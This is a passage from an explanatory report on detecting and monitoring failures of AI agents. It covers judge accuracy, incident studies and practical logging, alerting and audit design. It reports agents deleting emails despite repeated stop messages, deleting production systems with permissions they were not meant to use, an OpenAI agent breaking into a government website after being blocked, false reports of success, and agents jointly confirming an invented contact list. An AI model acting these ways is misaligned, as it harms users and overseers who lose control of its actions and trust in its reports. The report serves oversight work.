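Judges also miss errors. Two people checked 45 of the traces that Huang and colleagues' judge had labelled. Both accepted 64 of its 73 labels, but together they found 21 more errors, five of which both had found independently. The judge found about 93% of the errors that both people accepted. If all 21 extra errors are real, it found closer to 78%. Detecting many of the missed errors required evidence from distant parts of the trace. At the support desk, the agent's summary of the fraud case seems fine unless the judge connects it to a sentence the customer wrote much earlier.

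Other facts, such as the support desk customer's cancelled card, are not in the trace. Missing information can also lead a judge to report failures without enough evidence. Tang and colleagues' judge reported agent mistakes that could be assessed only from project files missing from the log.

Deciding why something failed is harder than deciding whether it did. Tang and colleagues' judge matched the experts' agreed labels 96% of the time on whether an episode had been resolved, but only 72% of the time on its cause and 64% on how much damage it did. People found these questions difficult too, and two experts agreed on the cause 65% of the time. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that several judges given identical information disagreed about the detailed reasons for a failure. Tools that try to find the exact agent and step at fault face a harder version of this problem.

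Better procedures help. Pitre and colleagues found that models labelling a whole debate in one go were unreliable, especially with the detailed labels. When models first summarised the debate and gathered evidence for each error, their labels came close to those that people had settled on, scoring 0.91 out of 1 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones. (The score, called F1, falls both when the judge misses labels and when it adds wrong ones.)

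Adding judges is a less dependable remedy. Huang and colleagues had four models label the same 90 traces. Their main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 90% of the errors that at least three of the four reported, but about 70 of its roughly 227 labels lacked that level of agreement. Those 70 could be false alarms or errors that only Gemini detected. Judges that agree may also share a mistake, as Kohli's nine models sometimes did.

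### Why these samples give no failure rate for current systems

The percentages in these studies depend heavily on how the researchers collected the recordings, so they are not reliable estimates of the chance that a deployed system will fail.

| Collection | What it records | Models or tools | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Agent teams on benchmark tasks | Five models, including GPT-4o | 75% of traces have a failure mode |
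| Luan and colleagues | Agent teams on web tasks, mostly from a "hard" set | DeepSeek V4 Flash | At least 89% of runs failed |
| Pitre and colleagues | Debates on benchmark questions | Open models, some very small | 49% of attempts failed |
| Potts and Sudhof | Free public chatbot, 2023–24 | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 63% of conversations had a failure |
| Tang and colleagues | Coding sessions in public projects, 2024–26 | Mainly Cursor and Claude Code, where recorded | 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions |

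In the first three, researchers chose the tasks, and harder tasks or weaker models produce more failures. Giving the debating agents access to relevant documents also cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 75% to 36%. A company's agents may fail more or less often than these, depending on how hard their work is and how good their tools are.

The last two come from real use, but their users may not be typical. WildChat's users had agreed to make their conversations public, which probably discouraged people with private medical or financial problems. Potts and Sudhof also removed explicit and adversarial chats and those the model refused at once. The developers in Tang and colleagues' study had left their chat logs in public code repositories or chosen to share them, and developers working on a bank's private code may behave differently. One session can also contain several episodes,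 so dividing the 16,118 episodes by the 20,574 sessions does not give the share of sessions that went wrong.

The models also keep changing. Tang and colleagues found that failures became less frequent over their study period, but a growing share of them involved violated instructions or false reports of success. Their data ends in April 2026, and several models have been released since then.

A company could estimate its own system's failure rate by choosing conversations at random, including those that ended without a complaint, and finding out what happened afterwards. Researchers in the Penda trial did this follow-up by phoning patients. A support desk could phone customers a week after a refund and ask whether the money had arrived.

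## Incidents in deployed systems

Most of the failures in those recordings had no known consequences. Incident reports, by contrast, start from a consequence, such as a lost database or a driverless car entering an area where road workers are present. Journalists, companies and officials then try to work out how it happened.

### A study of 695 incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected 695 incidents in which something went wrong between an AI agent and the people using or encountering it. They drew on two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which summarise publicly reported cases and link to the news coverage, and which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched these records for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and had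 950 candidates after removing duplicates.

They then checked each candidate against its sources and excluded 255. In 135 of these the system was not an agent, in 52 it had caused no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the harm did not arise in the interaction with people (a dispute over training data, for example). They define an agent broadly, and the incidents, which go back to 2016, include voice assistants, companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot.

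Two researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped the descriptions into failure modes. The team revised the definitions over more than 16 rounds. The two researchers then separately labelled the same 139 incidents. Their agreement was good, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for the level of autonomy, but, as with MAST, the labellers had helped write the definitions.

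The 12 resulting failure modes fall into three stages. "During interaction" covers what people can see and control while the agent works. "When wrong" covers whether anyone notices an error, stops it and repairs the damage. "Over time" covers changes that build up with repeated use, such as permissions that remain after they are no longer needed. The table shows the modes most relevant to escalation and control. In a high-autonomy incident, the agent took the lead and people only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched.

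| Stage | What went wrong | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| During interaction | The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| When wrong | Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| When wrong | Someone could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
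| When wrong | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| When wrong | The people affected could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Permission granted for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 28 |

One incident can appear in several rows.

Wang and colleagues stress that these counts are not rates of occurrence. Nobody knows how many times people used the same agents without trouble. The rows are also hard to compare, because an error has to come to light before anyone can report it, so the 152 failures labelled "undetected" include only those that somebody eventually noticed.

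Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 eligible incidents, roughly a quarter of all those in the repositories. None of the 23 needed a new category, which is some evidence that the list of modes is complete, but not that the counts are accurate. The study also leaves out failures that happen entirely between agents, so it reveals little about coordination breakdowns in multi-agent systems.

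### The same model in a different configuration

Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on the agent's configuration as well as the model inside it. They use "configuration" to mean how much the agent does between points of human involvement, whether any such point comes before the step that matters, and whether anyone can reverse the result.

A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. If Operator had only been able to report what it found, the same model given the same request would have returned a list. A test of whether Operator can find eggs for sale would give the same score in both cases.

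The argument has merit, but the incidents alone are weak evidence for it. Wang and colleagues compared different products over a decade instead of running the experiment they recommend, which tests one model in several configurations. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so some of the differences they describe may come from newer models or from changes in what journalists cover. The model also matters, since one that reliably asked before spending money would not have charged the journalist's card without permission.

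### Stop messages that did not stop the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It then deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox.

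Yue, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait. Compaction is often useful, and summarising old material instead of deleting it was one of the changes that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. But a summary can omit a restriction on what the agent may do while keeping everything it needs to finish its task.

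Willison also describes Yue's screenshots. At 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02, then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and ended the process.

The agent failed by deleting emails without permission and continuing after Yue objected. An accuracy monitor might not have detected this. If it compared the emails the agent chose with the ones Yue would have chosen, the two could have matched closely. The monitor would also have shown no problem during the weeks on the test inbox, because the agent was sorting email well. More tests of the same kind would also have gone well, since the inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

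Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why the stop messages had no effect, since Yue sent them afterwards. The harness may have held them until the running commands finished, but this is a guess.

### A second approval that never happened

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. In mid-December 2025, its engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* cites four people who said Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption to the service lasted 13 hours.

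Such changes would normally need a second person's approval. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer running them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers involved did not need anyone else's approval. Wang and colleagues describe this as an agent inheriting an engineer's place in a governance process. A two-person rule assumes that two people each make a decision, but here the agent decided what to do using one engineer's permissions.

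In a statement, Amazon blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

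Amazon is right that the permissions were wrong. Anyone with that role could have deleted the environment. But the permissions explain only why the deletion went through, not why Kiro chose it, and Amazon gives no evidence of how often an engineer in the same position would have made the same choice. Either a narrower role or a more cautious agent would have prevented the deletion, so a company trying to avoid a repeat doesn't have to decide whether the permissions or Kiro's choice was the "real" cause.

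It is less clear that Kiro got past a working check. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for access to production (the live system that customers use) among the safeguards it added afterwards. This suggests that the earlier approval may have been a custom that software did not enforce and engineers could skip. If so, Kiro did not get past a barrier, and a person in a hurry could have done the same thing.

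A monitor that scored Kiro's work step by step could easily have missed the problem. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a reasonable way to repair a test system, and the rebuilt environment may have been free of the original bug. Each command had the necessary permission, although nobody at Amazon had approved the 13-hour interruption that resulted. An outage alarm would have sounded only once the service was down. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) makes the general point that a log can list dozens of approved operations without showing what they lead to.

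### A database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes.

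1. The agent found that some login credentials did not match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway a single delete command with that token.
5. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups, within nine seconds.

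Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete data. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to the whole account. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed and that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

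This incident resembles the wrong refund at the support desk in that neither Railway's interface nor the agent checked the other's assumptions. Railway had built the interface for other software and assumed that anyone sending a valid deletion request had already decided to delete something. The agent had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, according to the explanation it wrote for Crane afterwards.

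That explanation, which Crane calls a confession, may not be accurate, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without reliable access to what caused it. Tang and colleagues found that coding agents also sometimes misreport their own work.

The agent made a mistake that a better model might make less often, but the case is also the clearest support for Wang and colleagues' conclusion about configuration. If a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before removing the data, and the person could undo the deletion in that time. If software sent the same instruction directly, Railway removed the data at once, so a bad guess could not be reversed. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, a fix that works whichever model sends the command.

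A monitor on Railway's side would have recorded an authenticated request and a successful deletion, as it would for a customer's own scripts. One on the agent's side might have flagged the word "delete", but nine seconds is too short for a person to read an alert and respond.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered all of the data. The company keeps separate disaster backups offsite, but the delete command had made the backups look unavailable on screen. Some of the harm therefore occurred because nobody could tell PocketOS that its data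 still existed.

### A good safety record and a closed freeway

On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into an active construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other cities too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press). The company said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

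Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports this figure alongside the DMV's order. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June.

A crash rate is the number of injury crashes divided by the number of miles driven. When three cars drive through a construction site and hit nobody, they add a little mileage but no crashes, so the rate improves very slightly. The rate does not account for the workers who had to watch for the cars.

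A good overall crash rate is also compatible with poor performance on one type of road. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers covering the same routes would have 5% of their injury crashes on freeways, and that Waymo's cars were no safer than people there. Waymo could still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall if its cars had 86% fewer on other roads. Waymo opened its freeway service only in late 2025 and paused it for part of 2026, so freeways may well account for a small share of its miles.

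Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes on May 18. The company stopped freeway rides and, in June, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to update their software, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cars returned to freeways in July, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* concludes that the fixes apparently did not fully solve the problem.

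The recall filing, as Freedom Bunker quotes it, allows for two explanations: the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or they may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A test of whether the software can identify cones and signs would reveal the first problem but not the second, because a car could identify every cone correctly and still drive into the zone to avoid another hazard.

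The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so when one car mishandles a situation, the next to arrive can make the same error. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, and three entered the same closure in November. As with panels of similar models, the errors coincide, so several cars can fail in one place even when the average error rate is low.

The November 6 incident was a failure of interaction between the car and people other than its passengers. Officers were slowing traffic so that somebody could clear debris from the road, which human drivers understand from how the patrol cars are positioned and how they move. According to Freedom Bunker, several officers had to block the taxi with their own vehicles, and the highway patrol had no communication with Waymo about it. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University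 of San Francisco says that autonomous vehicles are still safer than human drivers according to the data, but that they often cannot understand context.

The regulator therefore faces a trade-off. If the 82% figure holds on freeways, banning the cars moves some passengers into vehicles that crash more often. But the figure describes past crashes across the whole service, and the DMV had to judge the risk to workers if the cars kept driving into closed lanes. Without a crash rate for freeways, or a count of the construction zones the cars handled correctly, neither side can show that the other is wrong.

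### A warning that took three months to arrive

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia as part of an internal test. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one government health agency, then broke into a website of Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The website was real, but the agent was an internal version that was not on sale and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

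OpenAI found that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file, but found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says the site had blocked the agent and the agent got around the block (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

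Scoring the agent's answers would not have revealed the breach. A test that checked whether a spending figure was correct would give the agent the same mark whether it copied the figure from a published table or took it from a server it had broken into. OpenAI discovered the breach only when its staff searched billions of past training and evaluation runs for misbehaviour.

Then came the escalation, which passed through two organisations.

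| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the site | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | September 10 | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff read the email | September 11 | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | September 15 | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | about September 19 | 92 |
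| Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | September 22 | 95 |
| The government tells the public | September 24 | 97 |

(News reports often give June 18, the date in the United States, and therefore 84 days from the breach to the email. The date of Services Australia's first request for details comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.)

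Most of the criticism concerned the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". An earlier warning would have let Services Australia look for a weakness in its own website while OpenAI finished its investigation, although waiting for facts can avoid wasting the recipient's time with a vague warning. OpenAI apologises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepts that it should have handled its response better.

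The choice of recipient caused further delay. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia provides for members of the public to report security flaws, which staff checked once a day. They read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and a weekend followed. Because the email's subject was a "security vulnerability", they first tested whether the flaw existed. This is sensible for tips from strangers, most of which are presumably less serious, but this email came from a large AI company reporting that its own agent had already got in.

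OpenAI had an earlier chance to raise the warning in person. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. The incident was an escalation failure because the warning came late and without a clear sign that it was urgent.

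But the longest delay was the 54 days before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach. The government's systems did not detect it in that time either, and Jose and Thomas report that Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why. Quicker notice would have shortened the 92 days before the news reached his office by at most about a third.

In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including mandatory reporting of such breaches within a fixed time. HeadTopics reports that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Without that protection, a reporting duty could discourage companies from looking for breaches.

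### What the case reports leave out

These incidents became public in different ways. Yue and Crane wrote about what happened to them, Amazon employees spoke to a newspaper, a bystander filmed the taxi, and OpenAI searched its old runs. If a similar failure happens inside a company and nobody discloses it, no incident repository will contain it. Repositories can also miss public incidents. Wang and colleagues compared the incidents with "agent" in the title in two repositories, which had 20 and 16, and found only six in both.

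Incident reports also omit what went right. Nobody has published how many construction zones Waymo's cars avoided after the July update, or how often Kiro's request for authorisation has stopped a bad change. This makes it impossible to judge a safeguard from incidents alone. Suppose half of all reported deletions happened at companies that require a person to approve such actions. The same reports could make that rule look useful or harmful, depending on how many companies have it. If 90% do, companies without the rule have deletions at nine times the rate of those with it, and the rule looks very useful. If only 10% do, the companies with the rule have the higher rate, again by a factor of nine, and it looks harmful.

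Records of the same event can disagree. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes an agent that "reportedly tried to delete" her emails, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails. The OECD uses AI to write its incident summaries. Its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes "significant data loss", which was accurate until Railway recovered the database. A researcher who coded severity from these summaries could easily record a temporary loss as permanent.

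Retelling an incident can also introduce errors. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Huang's essay describes this as a target for engineers to use the tool for 80% of their weekly work, which would put far more pressure on them to delegate. Other disagreements originate with the people involved. The Financial Times reported a second, earlier disruption at Amazon and quoted the company as saying that both were user error. Amazon later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

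Accounts of causes are the least reliable part of these incident reports, because the people who know most usually have a reason to stress one cause over another. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blames access controls. Crane, who lost his customers' bookings, blames Cursor and Railway. Railway wants developers to keep using agents on its platform, and recommends its own safer tools.

A complete trace could answer many of these questions, but companies rarely publish one. Wang and colleagues found that neither repository records several facts a trace would contain: how autonomously an agent was running, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, and whether anyone could undo the result. In the Amazon case, a trace would show whether the engineer saw Kiro's plan to delete the environment before Kiro carried it out.

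## What a monitor should record and when it should alert

A company that wants a complete trace of its own system has to set up logging before anything goes wrong. Most proposed designs add signals that somebody watches, audits of cases that raised no alarm, and rules for responding.

### One record of the whole case

The support desk's sorting model, agent, refund tool and review queue may each keep a separate log. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. Engineers who run large websites address the same problem with distributed tracing. The first component to receive a request gives it an identifier, and every later component adds that identifier to its own records. Each piece of work, called a span, also carries the identifier of the span that triggered it, so engineers can reconstruct the order of the steps.

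OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common formats for these records. Its conventions for generative AI include standard names for model calls, agent runs and tool calls, which makes it easier to combine records from different suppliers. Recording people's actions takes extra work, because the reviewer's decision appears in the trace only if the review screen writes it there. A trace usually covers a single request, so the company needs a case number to connect a customer's first message with one she sends three days later.

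Here is a joined record of the case in which the agent's summary left out the unknown purchase:

| Step | Set off by | Time | Who or what | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Monday 09:00 | Customer | Reports two charges and asks for one back |
| 2 | 1 | 09:00 | Sorting model | Labels the message "billing: duplicate charge" |
| 3 | 2 | 09:01 | Agent | Asks when the second charge appeared |
| 4 | 3 | 09:02 | Customer | Gives the date and adds that she never made that purchase |
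| 5 | 4 | 09:02 | Agent | Calls the refund tool |
| 6 | 5 | 09:02 | Refund tool | Returns the money and reports success |
| 7 | 6 | 09:03 | Agent | Sends the reviewer a summary: "duplicate charge, refunded" |
| 8 | 7 | 11:47 | Reviewer | Reads the summary and closes the case within a minute |
| 9 | – | Thursday 14:20 | Customer | Reports another purchase she did not make |

The separate logs show a correct label, a successful refund, a quickly closed case and, on Thursday, an apparently new complaint. The joined record shows that the fact in step 4 is missing from step 7, and that a reviewer looked at the case 2 hours and 45 minutes after the customer mentioned the unknown purchase but never opened her messages.

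Recording what triggered each step is more reliable than sorting steps by time alone, because clocks on different machines can disagree. Rao and colleagues also cite work on large agent systems in which communication delays make it impossible to capture every agent's state at the same instant.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, linked to a named person who is responsible for that copy. If five copies share one login, an investigator cannot tell which one issued a refund. They also suggest logging both the message and what each agent inferred from it. In their travel example, the booking agent's record would include the assumption that the traveller was an executive. These entries are useful but not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what it acts on.

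Even a complete trace may not show who or what was at fault. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases: the record is incomplete, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find, or no decisive step exists because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better logging helps with the first case but not the last. A company can test its records by asking staff to use them to reconstruct a finished case and identify where somebody could have intervened.

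### Signals and how they mislead

Nobody can read every trace, so the company needs measures that point to the ones worth reading. Several are simple counts or times:

| Signal | Failures it mainly reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Message volume and loops between agents | Coordination | Hard tasks may need many messages, and an agent that gives up early sends few |
| Repeated or missing handoffs | Coordination, escalation | A handoff can arrive on time without the decisive fact |
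| Share of cases escalated | Escalation | A fall may mean better answers or more missed cases |
| Time until a person responds | Escalation | An average of answered cases leaves out those still waiting |
| Alerts left unresolved | Escalation | Staff can clear an alert without fixing the problem |
| Reversed actions | Interaction, coordination | The worst actions may be impossible to reverse, so they never appear |
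| Repeat contacts | Interaction | Some customers give up, and others return about something new |
| Final outcomes | All three | They arrive late and do not show what went wrong |

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and maintain agent systems, describes "message storms", in which agents exchange so many messages that the work slows down and eventually fails. An agent can also keep delegating a task to new sub-agents until it reaches a time or depth limit. Both failures leave a clear pattern in the message counts. An agent that stops too early is harder to detect, because its run looks short and efficient. Wang, Pei and colleagues argue that conventional log monitoring is inadequate for failures specific to agents, such as a bad plan whose steps all run normally.

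The escalation rate is especially easy to misread because a better detector and a worse one can have the same rate. The desk's first urgency detector sends staff 585 of 10,000 messages, or 5.85%. Suppose an update cuts this to 179 messages, or 1.79%. The update is an improvement if 80 of those messages are urgent, as the earlier comparison of two detectors showed, but it makes the desk much more dangerous if only 20 are.

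The share of alerts that are real would distinguish these two cases, since it is 45% in one and 11% in the other. It can also reveal a problem that a standard accuracy score misses. IHI's *AI Monitoring* describes a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return to hospital. The model had an acceptable AUC, which is the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient who returns than to a random patient who doesn't. But most patients it flagged as high-risk did not return. IHI warns that a care team would quickly learn to ignore such alerts.

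A detector can miss most emergencies even if all its alerts are real. For example, it might flag only the 20 most obvious emergencies out of 100 and miss the other 80.

Response times mislead when they cover only answered alerts. If staff always take the newest of the first detector's alerts, they might answer 200 a day within minutes while another 385 go unread. The average response time would look excellent. Reporting the age of the oldest unanswered alert as well would reveal the backlog.

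Counts of unresolved alerts need a similar check. Penda Health counted visits in which the last alert was still red, which is more informative than counting clicks. But a support desk that lets staff mark an alert "resolved" without changing anything could bring its count to zero while the problems remain.

Repeat contacts and reversals are closer to what the customer experienced. They can reveal a refund to the wrong card or for the wrong purchase even when the original conversation looked successful. They are still incomplete, since users clearly signalled only 12% of the failures that Potts and Sudhof found. Final outcomes, such as whether the refund arrived, are the best evidence, but the company often has to get them from a bank or the customer.

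Any of these signals becomes less trustworthy once people have a reason to improve it. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this problem, known as Goodhart's law. If a manager rewards short response times, for example, staff will close cases quickly. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that agents trained on a safety monitor's scores may learn to avoid detection, so they recommend keeping those scores out of training.

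### Checking what nobody flagged

Every signal so far depends on a visible event. The ten urgent messages that the first detector missed may produce no alert, handoff or complaint, so someone has to read some of the 9,415 unflagged messages to find them.

A random audit works poorly here. If staff read 500 of the unflagged messages, they should expect to find:

500 × 10/9,415 ≈ 0.53 urgent messages

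Staff have about a 58% chance of finding none of the ten. If they find none, the true number could still be as high as roughly 56, by the same rule that applied to unseen harms in clinical trials. The detector's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 62% (90 out of 146) to 100%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, staff would have to read about 2,400 unflagged messages, roughly a quarter of the total.

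The desk doesn't have time for this, because its staff can read only 200 alerts a day. A 500-message audit would take them two and a half days, and the real alerts would go unread until they finished.

Staff could spread the work out by reading 100 unflagged messages a day for 30 days. If the detector and the mix of messages stay the same, staff could expect to find about three urgent ones. That would give a rough estimate of the miss rate, but only after a month.

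It is faster to look where missed cases are likely. The company could set aside messages that scored just below the detector's threshold, mention an unfamiliar purchase, or come from a customer who has written before. Suppose this group contains 400 messages, including eight of the ten urgent ones. The same 500 readings could then go much further:

| Group | Messages | Urgent | Messages read | Urgent messages staff expect to find |
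|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 400 | 8 | 300 | 6 |
| Everything else | 9,015 | 2 | 200 | 0.04 |

The audit now finds about six urgent messages instead of half a message, enough for staff to start working out why the detector missed them.

Because the sampling was uneven, the company has to scale up each group separately when it estimates the total. Staff read three quarters of the higher-risk group, so the six urgent messages found there suggest about eight in total. Applying the overall rate of six in 500, or 1.2%, to all 9,415 messages would wrongly suggest 113 missed cases.

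A weighted audit is also worse at showing that few missed cases remain elsewhere. Finding no urgent messages among 200 from the larger group still allows for about 134 there, because each message read stands for 45. The company should therefore read mostly higher-risk messages but choose some at random, as the missed cases may be of a kind nobody thought to look for. Risk should include the possible harm as well as the chance of a miss, so auditors should spend more time looking for overlooked fraud reports than for misfiled questions about opening hours.

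Reviewers' decisions need auditing too. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the estimated rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The test also works only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Catching an obviously wrong amount in a summary would not show that reviewers can detect the omission of a crucial sentence.

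Auditors also need a way to know the right answer, but Rao and colleagues report that reliable labels for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable.

### When every agent's monitor reads normal

In a system with many agents, a problem may be small in each agent but large in total. If a company gives each agent its own monitor, all the monitors may read normal even when the group is unhealthy.

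Suppose a bigger support desk has nine refund agents, each of which normally issues 100 refunds a day with a standard deviation of ten. Each agent has its own monitor, which raises an alert above 130, three standard deviations over the average. A badly worded policy update then leads every agent to issue ten extra refunds a day. Each monitor shows about 110, which is within the normal range, but the group's total rises from 900 to 990. If the agents' daily counts vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of √9 × 10 = 30, so the increase of 90 is three standard deviations and would reach the equivalent alert level for the group.

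But if all the agents are busy on the same days, the total varies much more, and 990 may be ordinary for a Monday. The company would then need to adjust for demand, for instance by tracking refunds per 100 messages.

Some group failures don't appear in totals. A billing agent might pass a case to a security agent, which passes it to a refund agent, which passes it back to billing. Each agent's log would contain a quick, valid handoff. Only an identifier shared across the logs would show that the same customer's case keeps circulating without an answer.

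Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, and each agent worked on the search for more than eight hours, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

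A monitor that checked each agent's commands for errors would probably have found nothing wrong, because creating a file and searching a mailbox are normal operations. A record of who created the file, and from what source, could have exposed the mistake on the first day. An alert for several agents repeatedly searching for the same thing without success could also have done this. Using models from different companies did not prevent the failure.

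### Who receives an alert and what they can do

Partnership on AI's September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, covers automated monitoring that watches an agent as it works and either stops it or passes the problem to a person. It says how strong this monitoring should be depends on the stakes of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, and what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers past sessions needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure.

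Applied to the support desk, the first two factors might lead to rules like these:

| Action | Stakes | Can the desk undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain opening hours | Low | Easily corrected | Record only |
| Refund $20 | Low | Only if the bank can recover it | Software checks the payment and the card first |
| Close a suspected fraud case | High | Yes, but not the thief's purchases in the meantime | The reviewer must open the customer's own messages first |
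| Delete a customer's records | High | No | Two people approve, and either can cancel during a delay |

Neither factor is enough by itself. Partnership on AI lists sending communications as irreversible, which is strictly correct because nobody can unsend a reply that a customer has read. But if the desk required approval for every irreversible action, staff would have to approve every reply.

The time available to intervene matters as much as the stakes. When an action is as fast as the PocketOS deletion, the check has to come before the command runs. Partnership on AI recommends layered controls before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check will catch everything. A check before each refund could catch a cancelled card, but finding that the reviewer's summary had lost a sentence would require a check across steps.

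A rough rule for deciding when to interrupt somebody is to compare the harm they could prevent with the cost of the interruption:

alert if p × r × H > c

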